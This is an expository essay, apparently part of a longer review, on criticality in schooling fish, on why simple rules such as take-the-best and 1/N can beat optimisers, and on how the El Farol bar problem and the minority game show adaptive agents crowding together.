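Fish schools are easier to study because researchers can film every member. *Signatures of criticality in turning avalanches of schooling fish* (Puy, Gimeno and colleagues, 2023) examined how sharp turns spread from one fish to another in recordings of fish swimming freely in a tank. The sizes of these avalanches followed a power law. Under a power law, doubling the size always divides the frequency by the same factor, so there is no typical size.

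Puy and colleagues describe this pattern as a necessary condition for criticality, and *Statistical Physics of Fish Collective Motion* (2026) interprets such avalanches as consistent with dynamics near a critical point. But the pattern doesn't prove criticality, because power laws can have other causes, as Klamser and Romanczuk (2021) point out in *Collective predator evasion*.

Poel and colleagues studied alarm instead of turning. They used recordings of schools of 40 young golden shiners, in which one fish would occasionally startle for no apparent reason and set off others. After the experimenters sprayed the water with a substance released by injured fish, the shiners swam closer together and their avalanches of startles grew.

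To locate the critical point, Poel and colleagues built a model in which a fish startles once it has picked up enough alarm from the neighbours it can see. They moved the recorded fish closer together or further apart in the model. Sensitivity peaked when the typical distance to the nearest neighbour was 0.3 to 0.4 body lengths, about as close as the fish could get. The real distances were 1.23 body lengths in calm schools and 0.68 in alarmed ones, so the schools stayed below the critical point but moved towards it when they sensed danger.

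The researchers measured sensitivity as the additional share of the school that responds when two fish startle instead of one. This was 3.5 percentage points in calm schools, 5.8 in alarmed ones and roughly 20 at the critical point. The fish were therefore giving up much of the sensitivity they would have had at the critical point.

False alarms may explain this. A fish that flees from nothing wastes energy and time, while one that ignores a real predator may die. When Poel and colleagues assigned a penalty to each error, the best spacing depended on the environment. In safe or noisy water, fish did best about two body lengths apart, where they had a clear view and copied few false alarms. In dangerous water, they did best near the critical point or even beyond it, where they would respond to almost anything. The critical point was best only at intermediate levels of danger and noise. The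 penalties were hypothetical, and the fish were bred in captivity and faced no real predator, but the calculation shows why maximum sensitivity can be a disadvantage.

Puy's and Poel's results don't necessarily conflict, because a school could be near a critical point for turning and well below one for alarm. Romanczuk and Daniels describe a wider shift from the idea that living systems should sit exactly at a critical point to the view that they benefit from being able to adjust their distance from it as conditions change.

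### Whether selection leads a group there

A group of fish might do best at the critical point but never evolve towards it, because natural selection among unrelated fish favours whatever helps each individual. Klamser and Romanczuk tested this in a simulation of fish under attack from a predator that swam twice as fast. The fish kept a preferred distance from their neighbours, tried to match their direction and fled if the predator came close. With weak matching they formed a disordered swarm, and with strong matching they swam in one direction.

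In schools of 400 fish, the predator caught the fewest near the critical point between disorder and order. Changes in direction also passed between neighbours most effectively there, as the criticality hypothesis predicts. To test whether this explained the higher survival, the researchers repeated each attack on an identical school whose members did not flee. The advantage of fleeing kept growing past the critical point as the fish matched one another more strongly. The low number of deaths near that point therefore came from how the school was spread out, not from a better response to the predator.

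Klamser and Romanczuk then let each fish's tendency to match its neighbours evolve, with fish that the predator caught less often leaving more offspring. The critical point was at a matching strength of about 0.9, but populations that started at 0, 5 and 10 all ended near 4.4, deep in the ordered regime. Selection was strongest just above the critical point, and it pushed the population away from that point. Fish that matched their neighbours more strongly than average gathered in denser parts of the school, where each was less likely to be attacked. Matching therefore kept increasing even beyond the strength that was best for the school as a whole.

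The increase stopped because neighbours can also mislead. A fish that sees the predator should turn away at once, but strong matching makes it follow neighbours that have not seen the predator. At about 4.4, this disadvantage balanced the benefit of following better-informed neighbours.

Changing the predator's agility and the fish's swimming did not alter the main result. Adding a second selection pressure that favoured disorder could move the final state into the disordered regime, but the critical point remained unstable. This contradicts the idea that agents adapting for their own benefit generally bring a system to the boundary. However, Kauffman reported simulations in which competing networks did move there, so the outcome depends on the model.

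### What organisms evolve to do

The statistician Cosma Shalizi has a more basic objection. In *The Edge of Chaos*, a page of his online notebook last updated in 2025, he argues that the usual evolutionary case is wrong about what nervous systems, immune systems and gene networks evolve to do. Selection favours them for causing actions that raise an organism's fitness, not for transmitting information or being flexible in the abstract. *E. coli*, for example, has to be able to digest lactose when no other food is available. A gene network that carries more information is no use to the bacterium unless it helps with problems like this.

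Klamser and Romanczuk's fish illustrate his point. Information transfer and survival both peaked at the critical point, so someone who measured only those two could easily have concluded that one caused the other.

The best reply is that effective action often requires information. A bacterium that can't detect lactose won't produce the right enzymes at the right time, and it gains more from telling its surroundings apart when they are more varied. Klamser and Romanczuk describe a model by Hidalgo and colleagues in which networks of on/off elements evolved to the critical state in varied environments. This supports the view that selection can favour criticality when organisms face varied conditions.

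However, the model defines fitness in terms of information, so it assumes much of the connection between the two that Shalizi asks supporters to demonstrate. Each network in the model could also reach a critical state alone, whereas a single fish cannot, because only a group can be ordered or disordered in the relevant sense. The reply is therefore more convincing for the genes or neurons inside one organism, which survive or die together, than for a group of competing individuals.

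### From the boundary back to the agents

Even if every adaptive system worked best at the edge of chaos, that would not mean its members should reason imperfectly. The golden shiners moved closer to the critical point mainly by swimming closer together. Earlier work on the same recordings had found no significant change in how readily each fish responded to its neighbours. A school can therefore move closer to or further from the critical point when the arrangement of its members changes, even if their decision rule stays the same.

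Perfectly rational agents could also form a system at the boundary. Suppose being eaten is 99 times as bad for a fish as fleeing unnecessarily. A rational fish then flees whenever the probability of a predator exceeds 1%, because at 1% the expected harm from staying (0.01 × 99) equals the expected harm from fleeing (0.99 × 1). Seeing a neighbour startle may push the probability above 1% for some fish and not for others, depending on what else they can see. If each startle causes 0.5 other fish to flee on average, alarms soon die out. If it causes one to flee, the school is at the critical point, and if it causes two, most of the school will flee. In all three cases, every fish may have drawn the correct conclusion from its evidence.

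Like Kauffman's light bulbs, imperfect agents can form systems of any kind. The simulated fish follow simple rules in both disordered swarms and orderly schools. To find out whether imperfect reasoning is adaptive, one has to vary how well the agents reason while keeping their connections and environment the same, and compare how they fare.

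## Why can a simple rule beat an optimiser when the environment is hard to learn?

Statisticians and economists have long compared simple rules with optimising methods by giving both the same data and seeing which does better on new cases. The simple rule often wins, partly because the optimiser has to estimate quantities that the simple rule ignores, and those estimates contain errors. A separate difficulty is that when many agents learn at once, their learning may never lead them to the best outcome.

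### Bias and variance

Suppose the owner of two cafés wants to predict how many customers each will have tomorrow. Over the long run, café A averages 100 customers a day and café B averages 110, but she doesn't know this. Daily numbers vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 20, and she has records for only four days.

She could predict each café's number from its own four-day average. This method has no bias, meaning its predictions would be right on average over many sets of four days. Any single prediction may still be far off, and the variance, which measures this scatter, is 20²/4 = 100. She could also pool the records and use one average for both cafés. Pooling is biased, because it tends towards 105 and so misses each café's true average by 5. But its variance is only 20²/8 = 50, because it uses eight numbers instead of four.

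The expected squared error of an estimate is its squared bias plus its variance, which comes to 25 + 50 = 75 for pooling and 100 for separate averages. (Tomorrow's random variation adds 400 to both.) Pooling has the lower error even though it wrongly treats the cafés as equally busy. With eight days of records, both methods have an error of 50. With sixteen days, separate averages have the lower error, at 25 compared with 37.5 for pooling. An owner who knew the true averages would beat both methods no matter how few records there were.

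### Take-the-best

The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein proposed a rule called take-the-best in 1996. A person using it to judge which of two German cities has more inhabitants checks cues one at a time, starting with the one that has most reliably pointed to the larger city. The cues might include whether a city is the national capital, has a top-league football team or has a university. She stops at the first cue that favours one city and chooses that city, whatever the remaining cues suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such rules non-compensatory, because later cues cannot outweigh an earlier one.

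Multiple regression, the standard statistical method, gives every cue a weight and adds up the weighted cues. To set the weights, it has to estimate how much each cue contributes once the others are taken into account, which is difficult with data on only a few cities. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared the methods on 20 data sets. On the cases used to set the weights, regression was right 77% of the time and take-the-best 75%. On new cases, take-the-best was right 71% of the time and regression 68%.

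*Heuristics as Bayesian Inference Under Extreme Priors* (2018), by Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love, disputes the idea that ignoring information is an advantage in itself. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a set of probabilities held before seeing the data, and revises it as data arrive. Parpart, Jones and Love proved that take-the-best makes the same choices as a Bayesian whose prior is infinitely strong. As the prior weakens, the Bayesian's choices approach those of ordinary regression. In their simulations, priors between these extremes did best, so giving some information less weight worked better than discarding it.

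The same is true of the cafés. A Bayesian owner who is certain that they are equally busy will pool the records, and one with no idea how much they differ will use separate averages. If her prior for the difference is instead a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10, she will give a café's own average a weight of two-thirds and the other café's average a weight of one-third. With four days of records, her expected squared error is about 67, compared with 75 for pooling and 100 for separate averages.

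This is a convincing reply to anyone who thinks take-the-best shows the value of irrationality, since a perfectly rational agent with a suitable prior would choose the same way. But it leaves open where the agent would get such a prior. If the owner's prior for the difference had a standard deviation of 100, she would barely adjust the separate averages, and her expected error would be about 98. She would do worse than someone who simply pooled the records, even though she had applied Bayes's rule correctly.

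### Equal shares

The best-known comparison between a simple rule and an optimiser comes from investment. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel Prize for working out how to choose the portfolio with the highest expected return for a given level of risk. His method requires estimates of each asset's average return and variance, and of the covariance of each pair of assets, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. For 25 assets, that means 25 + 25 + 300 = 350 estimates, and for 50 assets, 1,325. The simple rule, known as 1/N, divides the money equally among the *N* assets and requires no estimates.

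Average returns are especially hard to estimate. Suppose two unrelated funds both have a true average return of 0.5% a month, with a standard deviation of 5%. After ten years, each fund's measured average has a standard error of 5/√120, or about 0.46 percentage points. The gap between the two measured averages has a standard deviation of about 0.65 points, which is more than the true return. An optimiser will put more money into whichever fund happened to do better.

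DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, tested 14 models on seven datasets. The models were Markowitz's method and extensions of it designed to reduce estimation error. They judged each model on returns from after the period used for its estimates. None consistently beat 1/N on the Sharpe ratio (return above that of a safe asset, divided by risk), the guaranteed return an investor would accept instead of the portfolio, or the amount of trading required. Using figures typical of the US stock market, they calculated that the optimising methods would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat 1/N with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50.

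Kritzman, Page and Turkington blame the result on estimating returns from only the previous five or ten years, Collins reports in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*. In February 2009, just after the financial crisis, the five-year average return on large US stocks was −5.66%, while bonds had returned about 3%. No sensible investor would have expected stocks to keep losing money at that rate. The optimised portfolios won when the three economists used longer records, or even made-up but plausible returns, which in Bayesian terms gave the optimiser a better prior.

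Later studies have not settled the dispute. Researchers have claimed that various optimising rules beat 1/N, but Li warns in *Sample Selection Bias and 1/N* that results from a few datasets can depend on which ones were chosen, and proposes comparing the rules across many. Collins cites research which found that most of the reported advantage of optimisers disappears after correcting for selective reporting. He concludes that 1/N has performed about as well as more complex methods under limited conditions, and that nobody has clearly shown the complex methods to be better.

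The rule also leaves the investor to decide what counts as one asset. Collins points out that someone with two bonds and three stocks could treat them as five assets or as two groups, and the resulting portfolios would be quite different. *N* matters to optimisers too. In theory, more assets can only help them, but *Optimal Portfolio Size* (2025) notes that in practice each additional asset adds quantities to estimate and can worsen results on new data.

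An investor who knew the true averages, variances and covariances of returns could never expect to do worse than 1/N by her own measure of success, because she could always choose equal shares herself. This would be true even if 1/N beat every existing optimiser, because those optimisers have to work with poor information.

### Searching at a glance

In some tasks a simple rule does almost as well as an optimiser with perfect information. In *Optimal visual search with highly heuristic decision rules*, Zhang and Geisler (2025) showed four people a display with 19 patches of random visual noise for a quarter of a second. One patch might contain a small target. They had to click on the target's location or report that there was none.

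The best rule accounts for people seeing more sharply at the centre of their gaze. It gives each location a score of ln *p* + *dR* − ½*d*², where *p* is the probability that the target is there, *d* is how visible it would be there and *R* is the strength of the signal from that location. The score for "no target" is the logarithm of its probability, and the observer picks the option with the highest score. To use this rule, an observer would have to know the target's probability and visibility at each of the 19 locations, and outside the laboratory the visibilities change with every glance.

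Zhang and Geisler simulated a simpler rule that uses the same visibility for every location. For targets ranging from fine to coarse, it was almost as accurate as the best rule, which used the exact visibility at each location. The simpler rule was not more accurate here, but it requires far less learning.

The human observers were right 69.8% of the time, slightly better than the supposed optimum. That benchmark was too low, so the observers had not outperformed perfect rationality. The researchers had calculated it by assuming that random errors in the signals from different locations were independent. If about 45% of the variance in these errors is shared between locations, a simple rule can account for the observers' accuracy, probably because shared errors partly cancel when the observer compares locations.

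### When learning stops too soon

In the café and portfolio examples, the optimiser would win with enough data. But learning can fail permanently, even in a world that never changes, if what each agent has to learn depends on what the others are doing. Garnier-Brun, Benzaquen and Bouchaud (2024) studied this in *Unlearnable Games and "Satisficing" Decisions*, using a model from the physics of disordered magnets.

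Each agent repeatedly chooses one of two options, pictured here as two rooms. Every pair of agents has a link of random strength. If the link is positive, an agent gains that amount when the two share a room and loses it when they don't. If the link is negative, the reverse holds. Formally, agent *i* earns *S<sub>i</sub>* Σ *J<sub>ij</sub>S<sub>j</sub>*, where *S* is +1 for one room and −1 for the other, and *J<sub>ij</sub>* is the effect of agent *j* on agent *i*.

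Four people are enough to show how such a group can get stuck. Ann and Bob are close friends, as are Cal and Dee, and each friendship has a strength of 3. Each member of one pair dislikes both members of the other, with a strength of −1. If all four are in one room, everyone earns 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. If Ann leaves alone, she earns −3 + 1 + 1 = −1, so she stays. The others stay for the same reason, which makes sharing the room a Nash equilibrium. But if Ann and Bob left together, all four would earn 3 + 1 + 1 = 5.

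Garnier-Brun and colleagues' main simulations have 256 agents, each linked to all the others. If all the links are mutual, as they are for the four friends, the formula the researchers cite for large groups implies about 10<sup>22</sup> equilibria of this kind. Each agent keeps a running average of how much better one room would have been than the other, given what everyone else did. It usually picks the room with the better record, without analysing the equilibria.

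With mutual links and long memories, the agents settle on an average reward of about 1.40, which is about 8% below the highest possible average in a very large group (about 1.53). Learning is therefore quite successful in this case, since most of the equilibria are about 33% below the maximum.

A little randomness in the agents' choices raises their average reward further. If Bob wanders into the other room by mistake and Ann follows before he returns, both have escaped the crowded room. Too much randomness lowers the reward again, because agents also abandon good arrangements. The benefit depends on links being mostly mutual, and elsewhere in the model randomness generally reduces rewards.

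Garnier-Brun and colleagues present the result as an example of Simon's satisficing, since the agents end up with an outcome that is good but not the best. But the agents do not use Simon's procedure. None has an aspiration level, and without noise each always chooses what looks best on past results. When they settle, each is making the best choice given what the others do, so a perfectly rational agent who joined them and could not influence the rest could not improve on their choices. They miss the best outcome because they have no way to change their choices together.

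A planner who knew every link and could assign everyone a room could raise the average reward by about 9%. Garnier-Brun and colleagues argue that even the planner would need a time that grows exponentially with the number of agents to find the best arrangement. But in 2019 the mathematician Andrea Montanari described a much faster method that gets as close to the maximum as one likes when links are mutual, assuming a widely believed conjecture about the model. The planner's main advantages would be knowing the links and having agents follow the plan. Garnier-Brun and colleagues expect that if a sizeable share of agents ignored the plan, the average reward would fall to little more than agents could achieve by learning on their own.

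### Learning that never settles

Agents can also fail to settle because very short memories make them overreact. Suppose two friends are in different rooms and each considers only the last round. Each moves to join the other, so they keep swapping rooms and never meet. If they average over many rounds, one will usually change her mind first, which gives the other a reason to stay put. In the simulations, short memories produced such cycles and sharply lower rewards.

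Links that are not mutual cause a different problem. If Ann wants to be with Bob but Bob wants to avoid her, she will follow him from room to room, and no arrangement suits them both. As such links become more common, the agents are less likely to settle and their average reward falls. Beyond a threshold, their intentions keep changing chaotically, however long their memories are.

When most links are opposed in this way, the only equilibrium in a very large group is for everyone to toss a coin, which earns nothing on average. Unless the links are completely opposed, agents who learn from experience do not reach that equilibrium. Their choices cycle instead, and their average reward is positive, so the group does better than it would at equilibrium, although some agents are losing at any given moment.

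Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, had earlier found chaos with only two players. Each had 50 moves, with payoffs drawn at random, and gradually came to favour moves that would have done well against the other's past play. Depending on the payoffs and the players' memories, their strategies settled, cycled or changed chaotically. In the most chaotic games, a player might use a move often for a short time and then almost never, with a probability as low as 10<sup>−72</sup>.

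If the chaos is simple enough, a careful observer can predict a player's next moves by looking for similar episodes in the past. In the most complicated cases, this would require an unrealistic amount of data. Galla and Farmer conjectured that some games are "inherently unlearnable" because every learning method would lead to the same kind of chaos, but they tested only one method. They also concentrated on whether strategies settled, and chaotic play does not necessarily earn less than equilibrium play.

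Long memories made learning less stable in Galla and Farmer's games but helped Garnier-Brun and colleagues' agents. This is partly because Galla and Farmer's players add up past rewards instead of averaging them. If a move earns 1 point in every round and players discount the past by 1% a round, the total builds up to 100, while an average stays at 1. Longer memories therefore also make these players respond more strongly to small differences between moves. The games also differ, since Galla and Farmer concentrated on games where players' payoffs were unrelated or opposed, while long memories helped Garnier-Brun and colleagues' agents most when their interests were largely mutual.

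*The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) used a similar learning rule and found that chaos becomes more common as more players join. Forecasting can also produce chaos. In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu analysed several programs that learn from data their own predictions influence, as navigation apps do when drivers act on their forecasts. The programs reach stable predictions if they learn slowly enough, but at any fixed learning speed, their predictions become chaotic if their combined influence is large enough.

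A simplified example shows why the speed of adjustment matters. Suppose that traffic on a road, in cars per minute, equals 90 minus twice the apps' forecast, because drivers avoid roads that they expect to be busy. A forecast of 30 is exactly right. If the apps forecast 31 on the first day, only 28 cars per minute arrive. Apps that use each day's traffic as the next day's forecast then predict 28, 34, 22 and 46, and their error doubles every day. If they move only a tenth of the way towards the latest figure, the error shrinks by 30% a day. The slower apps do better because they give less weight to the latest traffic figure, but apps programmed with the formula for drivers' responses could all forecast 30 on the first day.

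## When does better prediction by each agent make the group worse off?

The navigation apps in the last example can all forecast 30 cars a minute and be right, because traffic responds gradually to the forecast. In other situations, any forecast that everyone shares and acts on will be wrong. The economist Brian Arthur gave the best-known example in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994). He based it on El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe with Irish music on Thursday nights.

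### A bar for sixty people

Each week, 100 people decide whether to go to a bar without consulting one another, knowing only how many people came in past weeks. The evening is fun if fewer than 60 turn up, so each person goes if she expects fewer than 60 and otherwise stays at home. If they all forecast 40, all 100 go, and if they all forecast 80, nobody goes.

Arthur concluded that there is no correct forecasting model that a rational person could work out and expect everyone else to use, so he simulated people who forecast by trial and error. Each had a random selection of simple rules, such as "the same as last week", "the same as five weeks ago" or "as far above 50 as last week was below it". If the last five attendances were 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35, these rules forecast 35, 76 and 65. Each person acted on whichever of her rules was currently most accurate.

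Average attendance settled at 60. About 60% of the rules in use forecast fewer than 60 people, and about 40% forecast more. This balance corrects itself, because if 70% of people relied on rules that forecast a crowd, only 30 would come, and rules that forecast about 30 would gain credibility. Individuals, however, never stopped switching rules. Arthur expected that more intelligent forecasters would change little, but he did not test them. When later researchers let agents evolve their own models of a similar market, the simulations showed no tendency to settle.

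Attendance can average 60 even when people choose badly. If 20 people go to the bar one week and 100 the next, the average is still 60, but everyone has a bad time on the busy night, and about 40 more people could have enjoyed the quiet one. If each person had a 0.6 probability of going, attendance would have a variance of 100 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 24 and would usually stay within about five of the average. Whether forecasting helps the group therefore depends on how much attendance fluctuates.

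### The minority game

In 1997 Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang turned the bar problem into the minority game, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *The El Farol Bar Problem*. It works as follows:

1. In each round, an odd number of agents, *N*, choose between option 0 and option 1. Those who choose the less popular option win a point.
2. Everyone knows which option won in each of the last *m* rounds, where *m* is the length of the agents' memory.
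3. A strategy is a table with one choice for every possible history of *m* results. If *m* is 3, there are 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 histories and 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 possible strategies.
4. At the start, each agent receives *S* strategies at random, which she keeps for the whole game.
5. After each round, every strategy that would have picked the winning option gains a point, whether or not its owner used it. Each agent then uses her highest-scoring strategy and tosses a coin if there is a tie.

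These agents learn from experience but never think about how the other agents reason. People probably don't learn this way. In *Symbolic Dynamics for Discrete Adaptive Games*, Shalizi and Albers note that psychologists have studied human guessing in similar situations since the 1950s without finding anything like the game's learning rule. The game is more useful for showing what can happen when many agents learn from the same record than for predicting what people will do.

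The usual measure of the group's success is the variance of the number of agents who choose option 1. Among 101 agents, at most 50 can win. In the random benchmark, where everyone tosses a coin, the variance is 101/4, or about 25, and on average 46.5 agents win. If 76 agents choose the same option, only 25 win. *Minority Games With Applications to Distributed Decision Making and Control* (2016) applies the same measure to wireless networks, where a lower variance means more satisfied users and better use of resources.

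### Worse than chance, then better

In *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, Savit, Manuca and Riolo simulated 101 agents with two strategies each. The variance was far above the random benchmark when the agents had short memories, below it at a memory length of *m* = 5, and lowest at *m* = 6. With longer memories, it slowly rose back towards the benchmark.

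In groups of other sizes, the variance per agent depended almost entirely on 2<sup>*m*</sup>/*N*, the number of possible histories divided by the number of agents. Savit and colleagues estimated that the variance was lowest when this ratio was near 0.5. In *Statistical mechanics of systems with heterogeneous agents*, Challet, Marsili and Zecchina later calculated a critical ratio of about 0.337 for very large groups with two strategies per agent. The crowded regime is below the critical ratio, and agents there do worse than chance except close to that ratio.

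In the crowded regime, agents overreact to what happened the last time they saw the same history. Suppose that when the history 0, 1, 0 first comes up, the agents divide almost evenly and option 1 wins. Every strategy that prescribes option 1 after this history gains a point. The next time the history comes up, an agent chooses option 0 only if both her strategies prescribe it, which has a probability of ½ × ½ = ¼. About 75% of the agents therefore choose option 1 and lose. The strategies that prescribe option 0 now gain a point, which cancels the earlier difference, and the third time the agents divide almost evenly again.

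This competition also destroys the information the agents are trying to use. When Savit and colleagues gave agents a memory of four rounds, each option won equally often after every four-round history, and no agent could win more than half the time. Five-round histories still helped predict the winner, but the agents could not remember that far back. Challet and colleagues showed mathematically that agents who learn this way in effect minimise the predictability of the result, not their combined losses.

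Above the critical ratio, there are too many possible strategies for the agents' choices to bunch together in this way. Some agents win more than half the time, and the group as a whole does better than chance. *Phase Transition and Symmetry Breaking in the Minority Game* adds that some agents settle permanently on one strategy. But each strategy has to specify a choice for every history. As the number of histories grows, it becomes harder for the agents' strategies to complement one another, and their choices gradually become as uncoordinated as coin tosses.

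The minority game is therefore poor evidence that more capable agents harm the group. The worst crowding occurs among agents with the shortest memories, and lengthening everyone's memory helps at first. Even very long memories only return the group to how well it would do if agents chose at random.

Giving each agent more strategies can make the group worse off. According to *Modeling Market Mechanism with Minority Game*, the critical ratio is about 0.34 + *S*/2 − 1, where *S* is the number of strategies per agent, so it is 0.34 for two strategies and 0.84 for three. A group of 101 agents with a memory of six has a ratio of 64/101, or about 0.63, which is above the critical ratio if each agent has two strategies but below it if each has three. Agents with three strategies are more likely to have one that picks the recent winner, so up to 87.5% of the group can crowd onto one side, compared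 with 75% when each has two.

### How a little correlation becomes a crowd

The variance in how many agents choose an option depends on how often they make the same choice. Suppose 100 agents each choose option 1 half the time. Each agent's choice has a variance of ½ × ½ = 0.25, so if they choose independently, the number choosing option 1 has a variance of 100 × 0.25 = 25. If every pair of agents' choices has a correlation of *r*, each of the 100 × 99 ordered pairs adds another 0.25*r*, and the total variance is 25(1 + 99*r*).

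| Correlation between any two agents | Chance that they choose alike | Variance of the total |
|---|---|---|
| −0.005 | 49.75% | about 13 |
| 0 | 50% | 25 |
| 0.05 | 52.5% | about 149 |
| 1 | 100% | 2,500 |

A correlation of 0.05 would be almost impossible to notice in any two agents, but it makes the variance about six times as large. A slight tendency to choose differently reduces the variance. At the lowest possible correlation, −1/99, exactly 50 agents choose each option every time.

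The same formula shows how much surges increase the variance in the crowded regime. When 75% of agents follow the last winner, the probability that two agents choose alike is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.25. The variance in those rounds is 25 × (1 + 99 × 0.25), or about 644. If surges alternate with rounds of independent choices, the average variance is about 334, more than 13 times the random benchmark.

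Hart, Jefferies and colleagues, in *Crowd-anticrowd theory of the Minority Game*, explain the whole curve by comparing groups of like-minded agents with groups that do the opposite. For example, if 30 agents always act together and another 30 always choose the other option, the two groups cancel out. If the remaining 40 toss coins, the variance is 10. If the first group instead has 40 members and the second has 20, the variance rises to 110. The variance stays low when each crowd has an opposing crowd of about the same size.

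### What randomness repairs

In *A thermal model for adaptive competition in a market*, Cavagna, Garrahan and colleagues (1999) asked what happens if agents don't always use their best strategy. In their version of the game, the probability of using a strategy is proportional to *e*<sup>points/*T*</sup>, where *T* is a "temperature" that controls randomness. An agent with two strategies one point apart uses the better one almost always when *T* is close to 0, 73% of the time when *T* is 1, and 52.5% of the time when *T* is 10.

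In the surges described above, a temperature of 1 would reduce the share of agents who follow the last winner from 75% to about 62%. That share includes the quarter of agents whose two strategies both prescribe the last winner, plus 73% of the half who have one strategy that prescribes it and one that doesn't. The variance in those rounds would fall from about 644 to 157, even though no agent had become better at predicting.

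Cavagna and colleagues found that, in a group of 100 agents deep in the crowded regime, randomness brought the variance below the random benchmark across a more than hundredfold range of temperatures. Randomness helped only below the critical ratio, and at very high temperatures the variance rose back to that benchmark.

Challet, Marsili and Zecchina showed in a published *Comment on* the paper that the return to chance at high temperatures was an artefact of simulations that were too short. They added that temperature makes no lasting difference at or above the critical ratio. In their *Reply to Comment on "Thermal Model for Adaptive Competition in a Market"*, Cavagna and colleagues accepted the point about short simulations but rejected the rest of the criticism. They concluded that below the critical ratio, any randomness above a threshold gives better results than the original game if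 the simulation runs long enough. This takes roughly *N* × *T* rounds, or 10,000 for 100 agents at a temperature of 100.

The correction shows that even very random agents are still learning. At a high temperature, one good result barely changes an agent's behaviour, but a long record of good results does change it. Agents who ignored their scores would only match the random benchmark. Randomness helps because it stops everyone from reacting at once, much as slower adjustment helped the navigation apps.

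### When only a few can see ahead

Crowding can also result from old information. Suppose 100 computer programs each send one job a minute to one of two machines, using only data on which machine was less busy a minute ago. If they all choose that machine, it receives all 100 jobs while the other is idle, and a minute later they all switch.

A program that foresees this can do well by choosing the opposite machine. If 20 programs do so, the jobs split 80 to 20, and the forecasters use the quieter machine. If 50 do so, the jobs split evenly. If 80 do so, the forecasters' machine is the crowded one, and if all 100 do, every job again goes to the same machine. Each additional forecaster therefore helps the group until half the programs are forecasters, and harms it after that. But these forecasters wrongly treat every other program as naive. A program that accounted for the 80 forecasters would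 choose the less crowded machine.

In *Collective Motion of Predictive Swarms*, Rupprecht and Vural (2016) simulated 5,000 agents moving across a square and consuming a resource that gradually spread out. Simple agents moved in whichever direction the resource increased most steeply. Predictive agents moved at the same speed but also considered where the resource would soon be.

The predictive agents knew where everyone was and which agents were predictive. To make a forecast, they first worked out what would happen if everyone followed the simple rule. They then calculated how they would respond, how their response would change the resource, how they would respond to that change, and so on. If successive forecasts had converged, the resulting forecast would have stayed correct when the agents acted on it.

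The forecasts never converged exactly. When all 5,000 agents were predictive, looking further ahead made successive forecasts differ more and reduced how much of the resource the agents consumed. In mixed groups, predictive agents did better than simple ones only while there were few of them. Those that looked ahead 0.03 units of time lost their advantage when there were about 1,850 of them, and those that looked ahead 0.1 units lost it at about 1,650. When only 1% of the group was predictive, looking further ahead helped over the whole range Rupprecht and Vural tested. At 20%, it helped only up to about 0.05 units.

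This is the clearest case in which an ability that benefits a few agents harms the group when all of them have it. However, the agents' forecasts became less reliable as more of them tried to predict, so the case doesn't show that accurate prediction is harmful. Their method of repeatedly revising a forecast may also have contributed to the harm. The simulations did not compare it with a different method, which might have found a stable forecast.

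A similar pattern appeared in a model inspired by fly larvae, whose body segments each respond separately to temperature. Nautilus' *Smarter Parts Make Collective Systems Too Stubborn* describes the simulation, run by a team led by the physicist Neil Johnson, in which each agent pushed left or right to move the group towards a target. When agents remembered only one or two past results, too many again responded alike, and the group zigzagged. Longer memories did harm for a different reason. Agents that remembered seven or more results treated a run of bad ones as an exception and were slow to change strategy. The group took the most efficient path when agents remembered about five results.

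### Can these games be chaotic?

The minority game works best at the boundary between games in which recent results don't help agents predict the winner and games in which they do. This resembles Kauffman's claim about the edge of chaos, but the boundary is not where the game becomes chaotic.

Shalizi and Albers proved that games of this kind can't be chaotic in the strict mathematical sense, in which tiny differences grow exponentially. If agents remember only a limited number of rounds and break ties by a fixed rule, the game must eventually repeat itself, for the same reason as Kauffman's light bulbs. They also showed that the game isn't chaotic even if agents remember their strategies' scores forever. Random choices make the game less predictable, but the game does not amplify that randomness.

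The game can still look chaotic because it may take a very long time to repeat. Shalizi and Albers estimate that a cycle can last at most 2<sup>*m*</sup> × *S*<sup>*N*</sup> rounds. For 101 agents with two strategies each and a memory of three, the limit is about 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> rounds. They suggest that researchers running simulations mostly see the long period before the game settles into its cycle.

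Their proof doesn't rule out chaos in Kauffman's looser sense, in which a change to one element spreads to many others, since his networks were also finite. It also doesn't apply to every market. Shalizi and Albers mention a model by Brock and Hommes in which traders can use simple strategies for free but have to pay for accurate forecasts, and this difference in information can produce true chaos.

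### Intelligence or correlated choices?

One way to separate the effects of intelligence and correlation is to keep agents equally capable and change the information they use. *Learning, competition and cooperation in simple games* reports simulations in which some agents responded to their own past choices instead of the shared record of winners. These agents had the same processing power as ordinary agents but performed much better as a group, and herding disappeared.

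But shared information isn't always harmful. In *Irrelevance of memory in the minority game*, Cavagna found that the game's main features remained when agents received a made-up history, as long as they all received the same one. *Memory is relevant in the symmetric phase of the minority game* later showed that real histories matter when the ratio 2<sup>*m*</sup>/*N* is below about 0.2. Near the critical ratio, agents do better than chance even with a made-up history, so they can't be succeeding by spotting trends in past results. They use the history as a common signal and learn responses to it that partly offset one another.

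The opposite test improves the agents' reasoning while leaving their information and strategies unchanged. Marsili, Challet and Zecchina did this in *Exact solution of a modified El Farol's bar problem* by correcting an error in how agents score their strategies. Suppose 51 agents choose option 1 and 50 choose option 0. An agent who chose option 1 sees that option 0 won and gives a point to her unused strategy that prescribed it. But if she had switched, option 0 would have had 51 agents and she would still have lost. Agents who ignore their own effect on the total therefore overrate the strategies they aren't using.

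Marsili and colleagues corrected for this by giving a small bonus to whichever strategy an agent was using. Any bonus improved both individual payoffs and the group's performance, and in the crowded regime even a tiny one made the variance drop suddenly. With the full correction, agents came close to a Nash equilibrium. At a ratio of 1, Challet and colleagues' formula implies that the variance in the best equilibrium is at least 19% of the random benchmark, and probably close to that.

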